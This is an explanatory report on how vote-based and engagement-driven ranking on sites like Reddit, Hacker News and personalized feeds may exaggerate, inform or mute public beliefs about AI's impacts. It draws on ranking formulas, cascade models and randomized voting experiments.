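# How online voting dynamics distort public beliefs about AI impacts

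## How votes and engagement decide what readers see

Online discussion sites and social media feeds receive far more posts than anyone could read, and most of them use their readers' behavior to rank those posts. Reddit, a network of topic-based forums called subreddits, counts votes, as does Hacker News, a technology news site owned by the startup funder Y Combinator. TikTok, X and similar services rely on predictions of what each person will want to see. Claims about the future of AI are ranked in the same ways. Some claim that AI will soon cause very large change, good or bad, such as mass job loss, human extinction or sudden abundance. This report calls these *dramatic AI predictions*.

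People who worry about this sorting suspect that it favors startling claims over careful ones and skews readers' *risk perception*, their sense of how likely and how serious a harm is. A related suspicion is that *crowd forecasts*, which combine many people's estimates into one, may lose accuracy when forecasters copy each other. Popular predictions that failed are easy to find but prove little on their own, because widely shared predictions can also turn out accurate or too mild.

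### Votes, scores and comment order

A signed-in Reddit user can cast one upvote or one downvote on any post or comment, and the *score* is upvotes minus downvotes. Mills notes in a working paper that under Reddit's older ranking rule, a post with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes ranked the same as a post of the same age with 10 upvotes and no downvotes. A reader who sees only the score therefore cannot tell a claim that divided many voters from one that a few voters liked.

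Comments also compete for visibility. Glenski and Weninger (2016) write in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that Reddit ranks each comment against other replies to the same parent and by default displays only the top 200, even on posts that draw thousands. A good rebuttal that arrives as comment 1,500 may therefore stay hidden, because it needs votes to be displayed and readers can't vote on a comment they don't see.

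Hacker News has no downvote button for stories, and users can downvote comments only once they have enough karma, a running total of the votes their own posts have earned. Readers who think a story doesn't belong can flag it instead, which lowers its ranking.

### Two published formulas

Programmers usually quote the Hacker News rule in this form:

$$\text{rank value} = \frac{\text{points} - 1}{(\text{age in hours} + 2)^{1.8}}$$

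The site sorts stories by this value, highest first. For a story two hours old, the denominator is 4 to the power 1.8, or about 12.1. The story's rank value is about 0.08 with 2 points and about 0.16 with 3, so one extra vote doubles it. The effect is slightly smaller in the published code. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, quotes a version that raises (points − 1) to the power 0.8 before dividing, so going from 2 to 3 points raises the value from 0.08 to 0.14. Even then, one extra vote lets the story age nearly another hour and a half before its value falls back to 0.08.

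Reddit's old "hot" rule, the one behind its front page for years, adds where Hacker News divides. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, *Deriving the Reddit Formula* reduces it to

$$\text{rank value} = \log_{10}(\text{upvotes} - \text{downvotes}) + \frac{\text{submission time in seconds}}{45{,}000}$$

with the time counted from a fixed date in the past. Each tenfold increase in score adds 1 to the first term, and 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) of later submission adds 1 to the second. So a post with a score of 1,000 ties with one that went up 12.5 hours later and has a score of 100. mitodl's *Sorting*, a set of developers' notes on Reddit's open-source code, gives the same exchange rate.

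Both rules make early votes count much more than late ones. The results below come from the two formulas, using the 0.8 exponent for Hacker News.

| Score before one more upvote | Extra age the vote offsets, Reddit "hot" | Rise in rank value, Hacker News |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 hours | 74% |
| 10 | 31 minutes | 9% |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 0.08% |

Neither formula describes a current site exactly, but the Hacker News rule has held up better. Shirriff collected the top 60 stories every minute for several days in November 2013 and found that most of them ranked where the formula predicted. The exceptions ranked much lower because of penalties, which applied to about 20% of front-page stories. A penalty factor of 0.4 makes each vote count for roughly 0.3 of a vote. The constants have also changed. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) compares two releases of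 the code and finds that the older one had a weaker age exponent of 1.4 and no penalties. Today the Hacker News FAQ confirms only the formula's general shape, points divided by a power of the time since submission. It states that "You can't derive rank from votes and time alone" and lists user flags, anti-abuse software, site weighting and moderators among the other influences.

Reddit's "hot" rule is mostly outdated. According to mbillard, in *An introduction to ranking algorithms seen on social news aggregators*, Reddit changed it in January 2014, and the company now keeps its ranking code private. The best recent evidence comes from outside measurement. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 posts of r/popular every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. Reddit orders this trending list the same way for everyone. Recent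 activity mattered most. Other things equal, a post with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 at the next snapshot, while a post with twice the total score had 48% lower odds. Presumably a post with a high total but few new votes is past its peak, though Chan and colleagues suspect that factors missing from their model also contribute.

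Comments also lifted posts. Among similar posts, those that had drawn more than 11 comments in ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up. Hacker News, by contrast, can penalize heavy commenting. According to Shirriff's reconstruction, a story with at least 40 comments and more comments than upvotes receives a severe "controversy" penalty, and one story fell from 5th place to 22nd as soon as it reached 40 comments. A prediction about AI that starts a long argument could therefore rise on one site and fall on the other, even if the readers and text were the same.

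### Feeds that predict what a reader will do

A shared list like r/popular orders posts by how people in general have responded to them. A personalized feed orders posts separately for each person, using that person's past behavior to guess what they will click, reply to or keep watching. Both are forms of *engagement-driven ranking*, ordering posts by clicks, replies, shares, votes or viewing time, whether observed or predicted.

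Unlike a pure voting site, a personalized feed can rank posts without votes. Suppose a reader opens three posts about AI and job losses and lingers on each, but doesn't vote or react. The order on a voting site stays the same. A predictive feed can count those visits as evidence of interest and may show the reader more such posts, even if the reader opened all three in irritation. Personalized feeds are also much harder for outsiders to check, because no two people see the same order.

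Reddit now has both systems. *Reddit is adding a 'for you' feed for recommendations* (Bell, 2026) reported in October that the app would get a "For You" feed and a separate "Following" tab for subreddits the user has joined. *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed* (Slashdot, 2026) describes "For You" as a mix of posts from those subreddits and recommendations based on the user's interests and activity. Most research on Reddit voting, including nearly everything in this section, predates the change.

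### Who votes

Only a small minority of readers vote on any particular post, but more than a small minority of registered users vote at least occasionally.

Mills estimated views of Reddit posts from the public view counts on Imgur, the image host that many posts linked to. In August 2010 an image on Reddit's front page drew about 137 views a minute, while front-page posts at that time drew about 5 votes a minute, or roughly 4 votes per 100 views. This ratio is only approximate because the two figures come from different samples of posts and some of the views came from people without accounts, who could not vote.

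*GuessTheKarma* (2018) reports on an online game in which volunteers judged pairs of images from Reddit. In its questionnaire, 63% of about 2,160 respondents said they voted on posts, but only 13% said they voted on Reddit's page of new submissions, where an extra vote has the most effect. Logs of actual behavior suggest that many users rarely vote. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded every click that 309 volunteers made on Reddit over a year while signed in. About half of them voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions. When they did vote, they usually relied on the headline. For 73% of the 41,540 posts that received a vote, the voter had opened neither the content nor the comments first.

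That finding applies to predictions about AI, where the qualifications ("if progress continues", "in a worst case") tend to be in the article and the predicted date in the title. Most votes on such a post are based on the title.

The few people who look at new posts have a lot of influence over what other readers see. Mills modeled votes in Reddit's world news forum in 2012 and estimated that a post collected an upvote about every 37 minutes on the "new" page and every 4 seconds on the front page. Some of that gap must reflect quality, since better posts reach the front page more often, but quality alone can't explain a rate several hundred times higher. In complete records for March 2009, 47.5% of all submissions never got a vote beyond the automatic one from the submitter, and 7.8% of submissions received 80% of the votes.

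### Changed opinions and changed visibility

An early upvote can change what later readers think of a post, because they see that others liked it. It can also change how many people see the post, without affecting their opinion of it.

*Herding* means following the visible choices of others instead of judging independently. *Social influence bias* is narrower and easier to measure. It is the change in a person's rating caused by seeing earlier ratings, with the content held fixed. *Position bias* is the effect of placement on votes. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) explains that social influence bias and position bias are hard to tell apart on a live site because the score usually determines the position.

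Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, got around this with an experiment. They showed paid online workers a list of 100 science stories and asked them to recommend the important ones. One group saw the stories in random order with no vote counts. From that group's choices they estimated two numbers, the appeal of each story (the chance that someone votes for it after seeing its title and summary) and the visibility of each position (the chance that someone looks there), and modeled the chance of a vote as

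$$\text{chance of a vote} = \text{appeal} \times \text{visibility}$$

A story at the top got about five times the attention of one in the middle. So if everyone looks at the top slot and a story appeals to 10% of those who see it, it gets votes from 10% of visitors at the top but only 2% in the middle, even though people like it just as much.

Hogg and Lerman then showed vote counts to other groups and compared the results with what the model predicted from appeal and position alone. Relative to these predictions, stories with the highest counts got about twice as many votes as stories with the lowest. The corresponding ratios were about 3 for appeal and 4 for position, so visible counts mattered, but less than either.

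Seeing the counts also shifted opinions. Among people who clicked through to a full story, 66% recommended it when counts were visible, compared with 50% when they were hidden. People also clicked less when they could see counts, so the increase might have come from their opening better stories. But it remained when Hogg and Lerman compared each story with itself across the two conditions, which makes this a fairly clean example of social influence bias.

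Showing vote counts made popularity more unequal but, surprisingly, did not measurably weaken the correlation between a story's votes and its appeal, meaning how much people would have voted for it on their own. When the most recently recommended stories went to the top, the correlation was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. In a fixed order, it was 0.45 without counts and 0.34 with them, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that crowds can still find the stories they like despite herding. But an exaggerated claim about AI can have wide appeal, and the experiment doesn't show whether the stories people like are true.

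Visibility also seems to increase engagement on a live site. Chan and colleagues estimated that climbing at least one place on r/popular raised the rate of new comments by about 8%. Since comments also helped posts climb, a small lead can grow for a while. The volunteers in *Consumers and Curators* changed the default sort order on only 3% of page loads, and they were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth.

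### From a vote to a mistaken belief

*Amplification* is the extra exposure a post gets under one ranking rule compared with a stated alternative. If 10,000 people see a post under a popularity ranking and 500 would have seen it in a newest-first list, the popularity ranking has amplified it twentyfold. A large audience alone doesn't show amplification, because the post might have drawn one under any rule. *Distortion* is a shift in belief away from what the evidence supports.

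For online voting to distort what the public believes about AI, four things have to happen in a row:

1. Votes alter scores.
2. Scores alter exposure.
3. Exposure alters belief.
4. The new belief is less accurate than the old one.

An early upvote adds a point, but later voters may outweigh it and leave the final score about where it would have been anyway. Researchers have tested this possibility by casting votes at random. Even a high score may bring little exposure if a moderator steps in, a controversy penalty applies, or a personalized feed gives more weight to something other than votes.

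Seeing a post may also not change what a reader believes. Someone who scrolls past a headline about human extinction may disbelieve it, already believe it, or soon forget it. Researchers cannot use votes and view counts to tell these cases apart. They need to measure what people believe, ideally with a comparison group who did not see the post.

People arguing about hype most often skip the last step, which is to show that the change in belief made readers less accurate. A reader might put the chance of some AI-caused harm at 5% when the best available evidence supports 20%. A dramatic post that moves the reader to 15% cuts the error from 15 percentage points to 5, even if herding and amplification boosted it at every stage. A post that moves the same reader to 40% raises the error to 20 points, so only the second post distorts the reader's belief. Telling the two apart requires an estimate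 of the right answer that doesn't come from the vote count, and for predictions about AI that may mean waiting for the outcome.

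## Four views of what voting does to beliefs about AI

People hold four views about whether those steps happen and where they lead. Some think votes and feeds reward alarm and wonder, so the public overestimates AI's effects, good or bad. Others think popular posts carry real warnings to people who would otherwise miss them. A third group doubts that feeds change many minds. A fourth thinks votes reward mockery and reassurance, so people dismiss predictions they should take seriously. Few of the people below hold one of these views without qualification, and some have made arguments that support two.

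### Exaggeration: alarm and wonder win attention

Mike Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, argues that "ideas that scare people are sticky" and that readers will take a scenario for a prediction however plainly the writer labels it. He draws on his experience writing a book of hypothetical scenarios. He says a scenario writer picks an apocalyptic ending and works backwards, writing only the steps needed to get there. Pearl told his readers not to base decisions on the book, but some still told him he had scared them and asked him for advice.

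Pearl criticizes three viral stories about AI, one of which the US vice president says he has read. If Pearl is right about labels, voting probably makes the problem worse, because most of the Reddit votes recorded in *Consumers and Curators* came from people who had opened neither the content nor the comments, and these voters won't see a disclaimer in the second paragraph. Pearl acknowledges that such stories can "clear away mental fog".

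Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, complains more broadly that "people judge through the sensationalized media output of their smartphone" (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *People are getting fake news on their phones*). Lichtenberg also writes of "algorithms engineered to reward panic and hype in equal measure", and uses both points to explain why a scenario of mass white-collar unemployment unsettled investors. The scenario spread, although the economist Tyler Cowen thought very little of it rested on sound macroeconomics. It is mostly Lichtenberg who applies these points to AI. Donovan's own examples in the article are about prices, such as people noticing more expensive groceries but overlooking cheaper televisions.

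The technology investor Mark Cuban blames the ranking software. TechSpot's *Mark Cuban says social media-fueled AI backlash poses a bigger threat* (2026) quotes posts from September in which he accused social media algorithms of "amplifying the anti AI sentiment far beyond any positive AI sentiment". He saw more danger in how people respond to what they see on social media than in swarms of AI agents. He also found it ironic that Meta and Google make money from feeds that turn people against the technology they are building. But Cuban is talking about sentiment, and someone can dislike AI because of copied artwork or a data center down the road without believing any dramatic prediction.

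Excitement about AI also spreads online. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) describes how OpenAI's chief executive went on X in January 2025 to deny viral rumors that his company had secretly achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Later that year, Fortune (2025) reported Altman's reaction to a Reddit thread full of praise for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He assumed the posts were "all fake/bots", even though he knew Codex was growing fast. His explanations included pressure from the platforms to drive up engagement and his view that "the Extremely Online crowd drifts together in very correlated ways". The latter is a fair description of herding, though Altman has a large stake in the subject and the crowd was right about the trend in this case.

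### Availability cascades

The best-known theory behind the exaggeration view comes from *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999), which predates Reddit. The paper describes a loop, called an *availability cascade*, in which people repeat a claim partly because others are repeating it, and the repetition makes the claim seem more plausible. The loop depends on the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Two kinds of copying keep the loop going.

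In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. In a standard textbook model, a risk is in fact minor, and each person has private evidence that has a two-in-three chance of being right. People state their opinions in turn, having heard everyone before them, and go with their own evidence in a tie. If the first two people both call the risk serious, the third should agree even if their own evidence suggests it is minor, because two signs outweigh one. The same is true for everyone who speaks after the third person.

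The first two people are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

$$\frac{1/9}{1/9 + 4/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

A thousand people may then agree on the strength of two people's evidence. Each of them is still more likely to be right by copying than by judging alone, which would make them wrong one time in three. But if all thousand had judged independently, the majority would almost never have been wrong. Real voters see a running score rather than a sequence of opinions, so these numbers don't apply to Reddit, but a high score there can still reflect much less independent judgment than it seems to.

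The other kind of copying is a reputational cascade, in which people go along with the apparent consensus to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. Doubts then disappear from public discussion even though no one has answered them. On voting sites this probably affects comments more than votes. Reddit and Hacker News don't show who cast a vote, so voters can disagree without risking their reputation, while a commenter who disagrees may get downvotes under a username that regulars recognize.

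Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State beside a former dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 frightening local news stories prompted a resident, Lois Gibbs, to organize her neighbors and seek national coverage. Studies reporting high rates of illness reached Congress and the press, and people who questioned them risked fierce criticism. Other scientists later discredited those studies, but by then the publicity had helped pass the 1980 Superfund law, which called for $1.6 billion in spending over five years. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that about 6,000 samples from the evacuated area and elsewhere showed "no evidence of environmental contamination" at Love Canal. Five years later, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems.

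Kuran and Sunstein call people like Gibbs *availability entrepreneurs*, people who try to start a cascade to advance their agenda, whether from selfish motives, altruistic ones or both. There are candidates on both sides of the AI debate. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) describes an organized effort to seed the internet with content about AI's dangers, and adds that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. On the hopeful side, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, applies the label to startup founders in *Availability Cascades*, because in his view their job is to set off a cascade around their product. He also gives the most direct account of how the theory applies to voting, writing that every like, reply and retweet spreads a cascade.

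Fortune (2026) applied the theory to the viral warning that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, posted when he resigned in September. The magazine offered the theory as a "less comfortable explanation" for the shift in opinion and called the mechanism "non-rational". Kuran and Sunstein would object to that word, because they see nothing irrational in learning from others when you know little yourself, and every person in the model above reasons correctly.

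### The social amplification of risk

A second theory describes how a warning changes as it passes from one group to the next. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why some risks that experts rate as minor cause enormous public concern. It treats news of a risk as a signal that passes through "stations", such as scientists, government agencies, news media, activist groups and friends. Each station can strengthen, weaken or drop parts of the message, and can attach new meanings. People's responses then have effects that set off further rounds of concern.

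In one example, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French rivals were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, from every producer, fell by more than 25%. By the same logic, an alarming story about one company's AI model could damage trust in every company's models.

Kasperson and colleagues list four features of information that can increase concern about a risk, which are its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and the images it calls up. A large volume of information can do this even when the coverage is balanced. When people already fear a risk, arguments among experts tend to worry them more, because it seems that nobody understands the danger. A long thread of rebuttals under a prediction of catastrophe might therefore frighten readers even if the rebuttals are good. Heavy commenting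 also helps a post climb on r/popular.

Social amplification includes both the extra exposure that a ranking rule gives a post and stronger reactions among people who saw the same thing. Critics have found this breadth confusing. The James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research organization, asks whether an amplified risk is "louder or riskier", that is, whether the coverage has become disproportionate or the danger itself has grown. Kasperson and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they reject the division between a "true" risk and a "distorted" one. Their framework can help explain how worry about AI grows, but it can't be used to judge whether the worry is exaggerated.

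### Information: popular warnings can be right

Both theories also say that public alarm can be useful. Kuran and Sunstein write that availability campaigns "often produce social benefits by overcoming public torpor", and their list of cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights and campaigns against smoking. Kasperson and colleagues say that social amplification can act as a "corrective mechanism". Technical assessments count deaths and damage but tend to leave out wider consequences. For example, assessments after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant predicted few or no deaths from the radiation, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter regulation to the whole industry.

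One view is that votes and reposts should spread warnings from AI insiders. A few companies hold much of the relevant evidence, and most people don't follow AI researchers or read technical reports. Without viral posts, they may get no information at all.

Coxon is the clearest recent example. "Do not underestimate the power of this technology," he wrote, adding that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was "not a marketing stunt." Powerful insiders have since backed part of his message. According to TechSpot, recent security incidents and warnings from Anthropic researchers led its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

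In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, is unconvinced by the denial. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a technology able to end civilization also sounds capable of everyday tasks like handling email. He argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the person giving it intends to sell anything. That is a good reason to discount an executive's endorsement somewhat, but it applies less to someone who is leaving. It also doesn't make the warning false, and Serazio accepts that the risks can be real.

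The bigger weakness is that Coxon and the executives were defending a warning, not the system that spread it. Votes inform people only if they favor sound warnings over unsound ones. Hogg and Lerman's experiment is only partial evidence that they do, because it tested whether popular stories were the ones people liked. Andreessen goes further, arguing that neither the size of a cascade nor its absence is evidence of whether the topic matters. If he is right, a warning's popularity is not evidence for or against it, and people who dismiss a prediction because it went viral are making the same mistake as people who believe it for that reason.

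### Small effect: feeds are a minor influence

Many people encounter AI by using it, hearing about it at work, or watching a funny video. Those who hold the third view think these experiences shape beliefs about AI more than any number of viral predictions do.

Andy Hall, a political scientist, comes closest to making this case. His *Memes > Doom* (2026) examines popular TikTok and YouTube videos and finds far more about memes, job hunting and stolen art than about extinction. He writes that "the public AI debate is far more normal than the elite one". By "normal" he means that the videos deal with immediate, personal matters, though many are strange or furious.

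Hall supports this view only in part. He thinks feeds mostly show people undramatic things, but he doesn't claim that they have little influence. He calls social media "a leading indicator worth taking seriously" because people begin to form opinions there that later appear in polls. One reader also objected that "Views aren't endorsement", since many of a video's millions of views may come from people who hated it or scrolled past.

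An earlier remark by Cuban also supports the small-effect view, though apparently he didn't intend it to. Three months before he blamed the algorithms, he said the big AI developers had lost the public relations battle "Because they all suck at putting people first" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Everyone agrees that you hate AI, but only Mark Cuban sees why*). If people resent AI because of how its makers behave, changing the feeds wouldn't reduce that resentment much. Both explanations could be partly right, and Cuban may see no conflict between them.

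Opposition to data centers is another case where feeds may not be the main cause. According to a tally cited in Fortune's article on Coxon, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Some of those opponents surely saw angry posts, but they could also see a building site for themselves. TechSpot reports that OpenAI and X accused China of running covert online campaigns to turn Americans against data centers, and that the campaigns had little impact.

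The theories of alarm are compatible with the small-effect view. Kuran and Sunstein expect people with good private information to resist a cascade. Kasperson and colleagues write that people rely on the media and each other mainly when they lack direct experience of a risk, and that experience can calm people as well as frighten them. This suggests that the small-effect view should be most accurate for claims people can check against their own lives, such as whether a chatbot is useful in their job, and least accurate for claims about human extinction, which nobody has experienced.

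### Muting: mockery and reassurance win votes too

The voting formulas don't inherently favor alarm. A community can equally upvote the claim that AI is a bubble, or a joke about people who fear it, and its members may then discount predictions that deserve attention. Kasperson and colleagues call the general phenomenon *attenuation*. Their examples are indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which were serious, well-documented hazards that the public mostly ignored at the time. They add that attenuation is partly useful because nobody could cope with worrying about everything.

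The best material on how this might work for AI is *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, by the programmer Dan Luu. Zitron is a popular writer who has argued for years that AI has stalled and its makers are doomed, and Luu finds nearly all his forecasts wrong. Luu suggests they remained so popular because Zitron's numbers let people feel that someone has checked, and because his anger "is a good way to drive engagement". Luu also quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who describes a loop in which a writer who takes "a provocative, edgy stance" gets more attention and likes, becomes more extreme, and eventually can't change position because it has become a personal brand. Zalewski says a writer with a more nuanced view gets no reaction, or scorn from both sides.

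Luu read what he believes was every major discussion of Zitron on Hacker News, and many elsewhere. Defenders often claimed that critics never addressed Zitron's arguments, even though earlier comments in the same discussion had done so. Reddit commenters reported bans from Zitron's own subreddit for posting evidence that AI had improved. Luu relies on their word for this, and says that other influencers also ban people this way. Still, the reported bans fit what Kuran and Sunstein call a local cascade, one confined to a particular group. Inside such a group, reputational pressure would work against anyone who takes AI progress seriously.

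Rebuttals also take more time than claims. Luu estimates that answering 90 seconds of one Zitron talk would take 30 to 60 minutes, even with all the facts at hand. On a site where early votes count most, that delay puts the rebuttal at a large disadvantage. This helps whichever side posts first, including people who post exaggerated predictions of doom.

Nobody seems to defend the muting view in full. Luu and Zalewski explain how a confident skeptic builds an audience, but neither argues that votes have left the public as a whole too relaxed about AI. Luu compares Zitron with Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for predicting extremely fast progress, and thinks their reasoning is about equally poor. This fits the more general claim that feeds reward certainty in either direction. Max Read, who writes a newsletter about internet culture, has described "The backlash to the A.I. backlash", in which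 well-known commentators push back against online hostility to AI. Their complaint that skeptics are loud online is close to the muting view, but it doesn't show that skeptics have persuaded everyone else.

### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to a few factual questions. The answers below are what each view would need to be true.

| Question | Exaggeration | Information | Small effect | Muting |
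|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do early votes have a lasting effect on scores? | Yes, often for weak claims | Sometimes, but sound warnings still rise | Later votes mostly cancel them | Yes, often for dismissive claims |
| What do votes and feeds favor, compared with a neutral order? | Alarm and wonder | Credible warnings | Everyday content | Mockery and reassurance |
| Does exposure change beliefs about AI? | Yes, toward bigger effects | Yes, toward bigger effects | Barely, or briefly | Yes, toward smaller effects |
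| Are the resulting beliefs more accurate? | No, they overshoot | Yes | Little change either way | No, they fall short |

The exaggeration and information views can agree on the third row and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about where people started. Suppose a reader puts the chance of some harm at *b*, the best evidence supports a higher figure *e*, and a post raises the reader's estimate by *s*. The reader ends up closer to the evidence whenever

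$$s < 2(e - b)$$

The same viral post can make one reader's beliefs more accurate and another's less accurate, depending on where they start. The reader in the earlier example, who starts at 5% when the evidence supports 20%, becomes more accurate with any increase of less than 30 percentage points, while a reader who starts at 20% becomes less accurate with any increase at all.

Voting could also exaggerate beliefs in some communities and mute them in others. For example, two forums of equal size might both start with an estimate of 20%, which is what the evidence supports. If voting pushes one forum's members up to 35% and the other's down to 5%, the average is still 20%. A poll that reported only the average would show no change, although everyone had become less accurate.

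In crowd forecasts, people who can see each other's estimates may copy them or learn from them. Copying could leave the crowd like the thousand people in the cascade model, with far less evidence behind its answer than its size suggests. Sharing reasons as well as estimates gives a forecaster who has missed something important a chance to find out before the forecast closes.

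## Whether one early vote changes the final score

In experiments with random votes, later voters sometimes cancel an early vote and sometimes copy it. The outcome depends partly on whether the early vote also changes who sees the post.

### What the cascade model predicts

The model of an informational cascade described earlier comes from two 1992 papers, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research that followed.

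Suppose people are judging whether a claim is sound, and each person's private evidence is right 70% of the time instead of two times in three. As before, everyone copies once one verdict leads by two. The first two people are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance that the crowd locks onto the wrong verdict is

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.49} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 15.5\%$$

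This happens fast. The chance that ten people give verdicts without starting a cascade is 0.42 to the power 5, or about 1.3%.

The error rate is 15.5% if people follow their own evidence in a tie. If they toss a coin instead, as in the main version that Bikhchandani and colleagues present, it rises to 24.7%, because the second person may have agreed with the first only by chance.

The same model shows what a planted vote could do. Say the claim is unsound, and someone adds a fake "sound" verdict at the start that everyone takes to be real. There is a 30% chance that the next person's evidence is also misleading, which makes the lead two and locks the crowd in. Otherwise the count goes back to zero and the usual 15.5% applies. The chance of a wrong outcome becomes

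$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.155 \approx 41\%$$

One fake vote makes the crowd more than twice as likely to reach the wrong conclusion, and two fake votes decide the outcome. But cascades are easy to break. Everyone in one can work out how little evidence it rests on, so a single new piece of public evidence may be enough to make people think for themselves again.

Real voting differs from this model in ways that don't all have the same effect. Everyone in the model has to choose and wants the right answer, whereas most people who see a post don't vote, and those who do may upvote it only because it was funny. Commenters can also explain their reasons, which should help, because the model's crowd reaches the right answer if people see each other's evidence as well as their choices.

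If everyone knows that the first person to choose is slightly better informed than the rest, the others should all copy that person, and the crowd's error rises to nearly 30%. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem. A forum has no such rule, so a well-known AI researcher who comments first could have more influence than the evidence justifies.

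Votes probably make copying worse because they are coarse. An upvote shows that someone judged a post favorably, but not how favorably. When people can give any number as their answer, and gain more the closer they are to the right one, each answer usually shifts a little with the person's own evidence, so later people can learn from it and cascades don't form. In Banerjee's model, cascades form even though people can choose any point on a line, because they gain only by choosing exactly the right one.

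The biggest difference between the model and Reddit is that people in the model always see the claim they are judging. On Reddit, a comment that gets an early downvote may drop out of sight, leaving nobody to correct a mistaken vote.

### Songs with real and false popularity

It is hard to tell whether a hit song succeeded through luck, because nobody can rerun history. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment that ran eight copies of the same music market at once. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to a site called Music Lab, where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier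 visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

Each song's popularity in the group without counts, where people chose independently, served as a measure of its quality. Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in that group. Results were also less predictable, as a song's share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere in the rankings.

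Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment in two forms. In the first, songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which is closer to how Reddit works. Sorting made success more unequal and less predictable. The sorted column changed the songs' positions and also made the download counts more noticeable, so we can't tell from this comparison which change had the larger effect.

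In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed people false information about how popular songs were. After a start-up period, they reversed the chart, giving the most popular song the download count and position of the least popular, the second most popular those of the second least popular, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real over time. Weak songs got more downloads than they otherwise would have, and strong songs got fewer.

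But the weak songs didn't keep their lead. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalyzed the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favored the worse one. In every pair, and in both worlds with a false chart, the better song gained ground afterwards. The song that had been first before the swap was now at the bottom of a page that people had to scroll. Among the second half of later visitors, it still got more downloads than the song that had taken its place, 99 to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other. The second result is effectively a tie, but still impressive given the song's position.

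Van de Rijt also compared early downloads with late ones in the original eight worlds. The table gives the average correlation between a song's downloads and its quality. The benchmark is the correlation in a same-sized sample of people who saw no download counts.

| Music Lab experiment | First half of downloads | Second half | Benchmark for second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
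| Songs sorted by popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was almost complete in both experiments. That is true for the random order but somewhat overstated for the sorted list, where a gap of 0.09 remained and one of the eight worlds moved slightly away from quality. A sorted list seems to slow the correction but not stop it.

### One random vote on a live site

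*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested ordinary users reading and rating comments on a social news site, whereas people on Music Lab knew they were trying out unknown songs. The site resembles Reddit, but the researchers cannot name it for legal reasons. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments one upvote, one downvote or no added vote.

The next person to see a comment with the fake upvote was 32% more likely to rate it positively. The increase is relative, so if 5 in 100 viewers would normally have upvoted a comment, about 6.6 would do so after the fake vote. This small advantage accumulated, and final ratings were 25% higher on average. MIT News reports that these comments were also 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

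Fake downvotes had no lasting effect. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor explains that some people added another downvote while others corrected the score with an upvote, and that these reactions roughly canceled out. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, suggested to MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if people on the site were generally generous with upvotes.

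A fake upvote might raise a comment's score by changing what people think of the comment or by drawing in more voters. Muchnik and colleagues found signs of both. The planted votes attracted attention and increased voting, and the same groups of users also gave a larger proportion of upvotes than they otherwise would have. The result is therefore good evidence of social influence bias as well as higher turnout.

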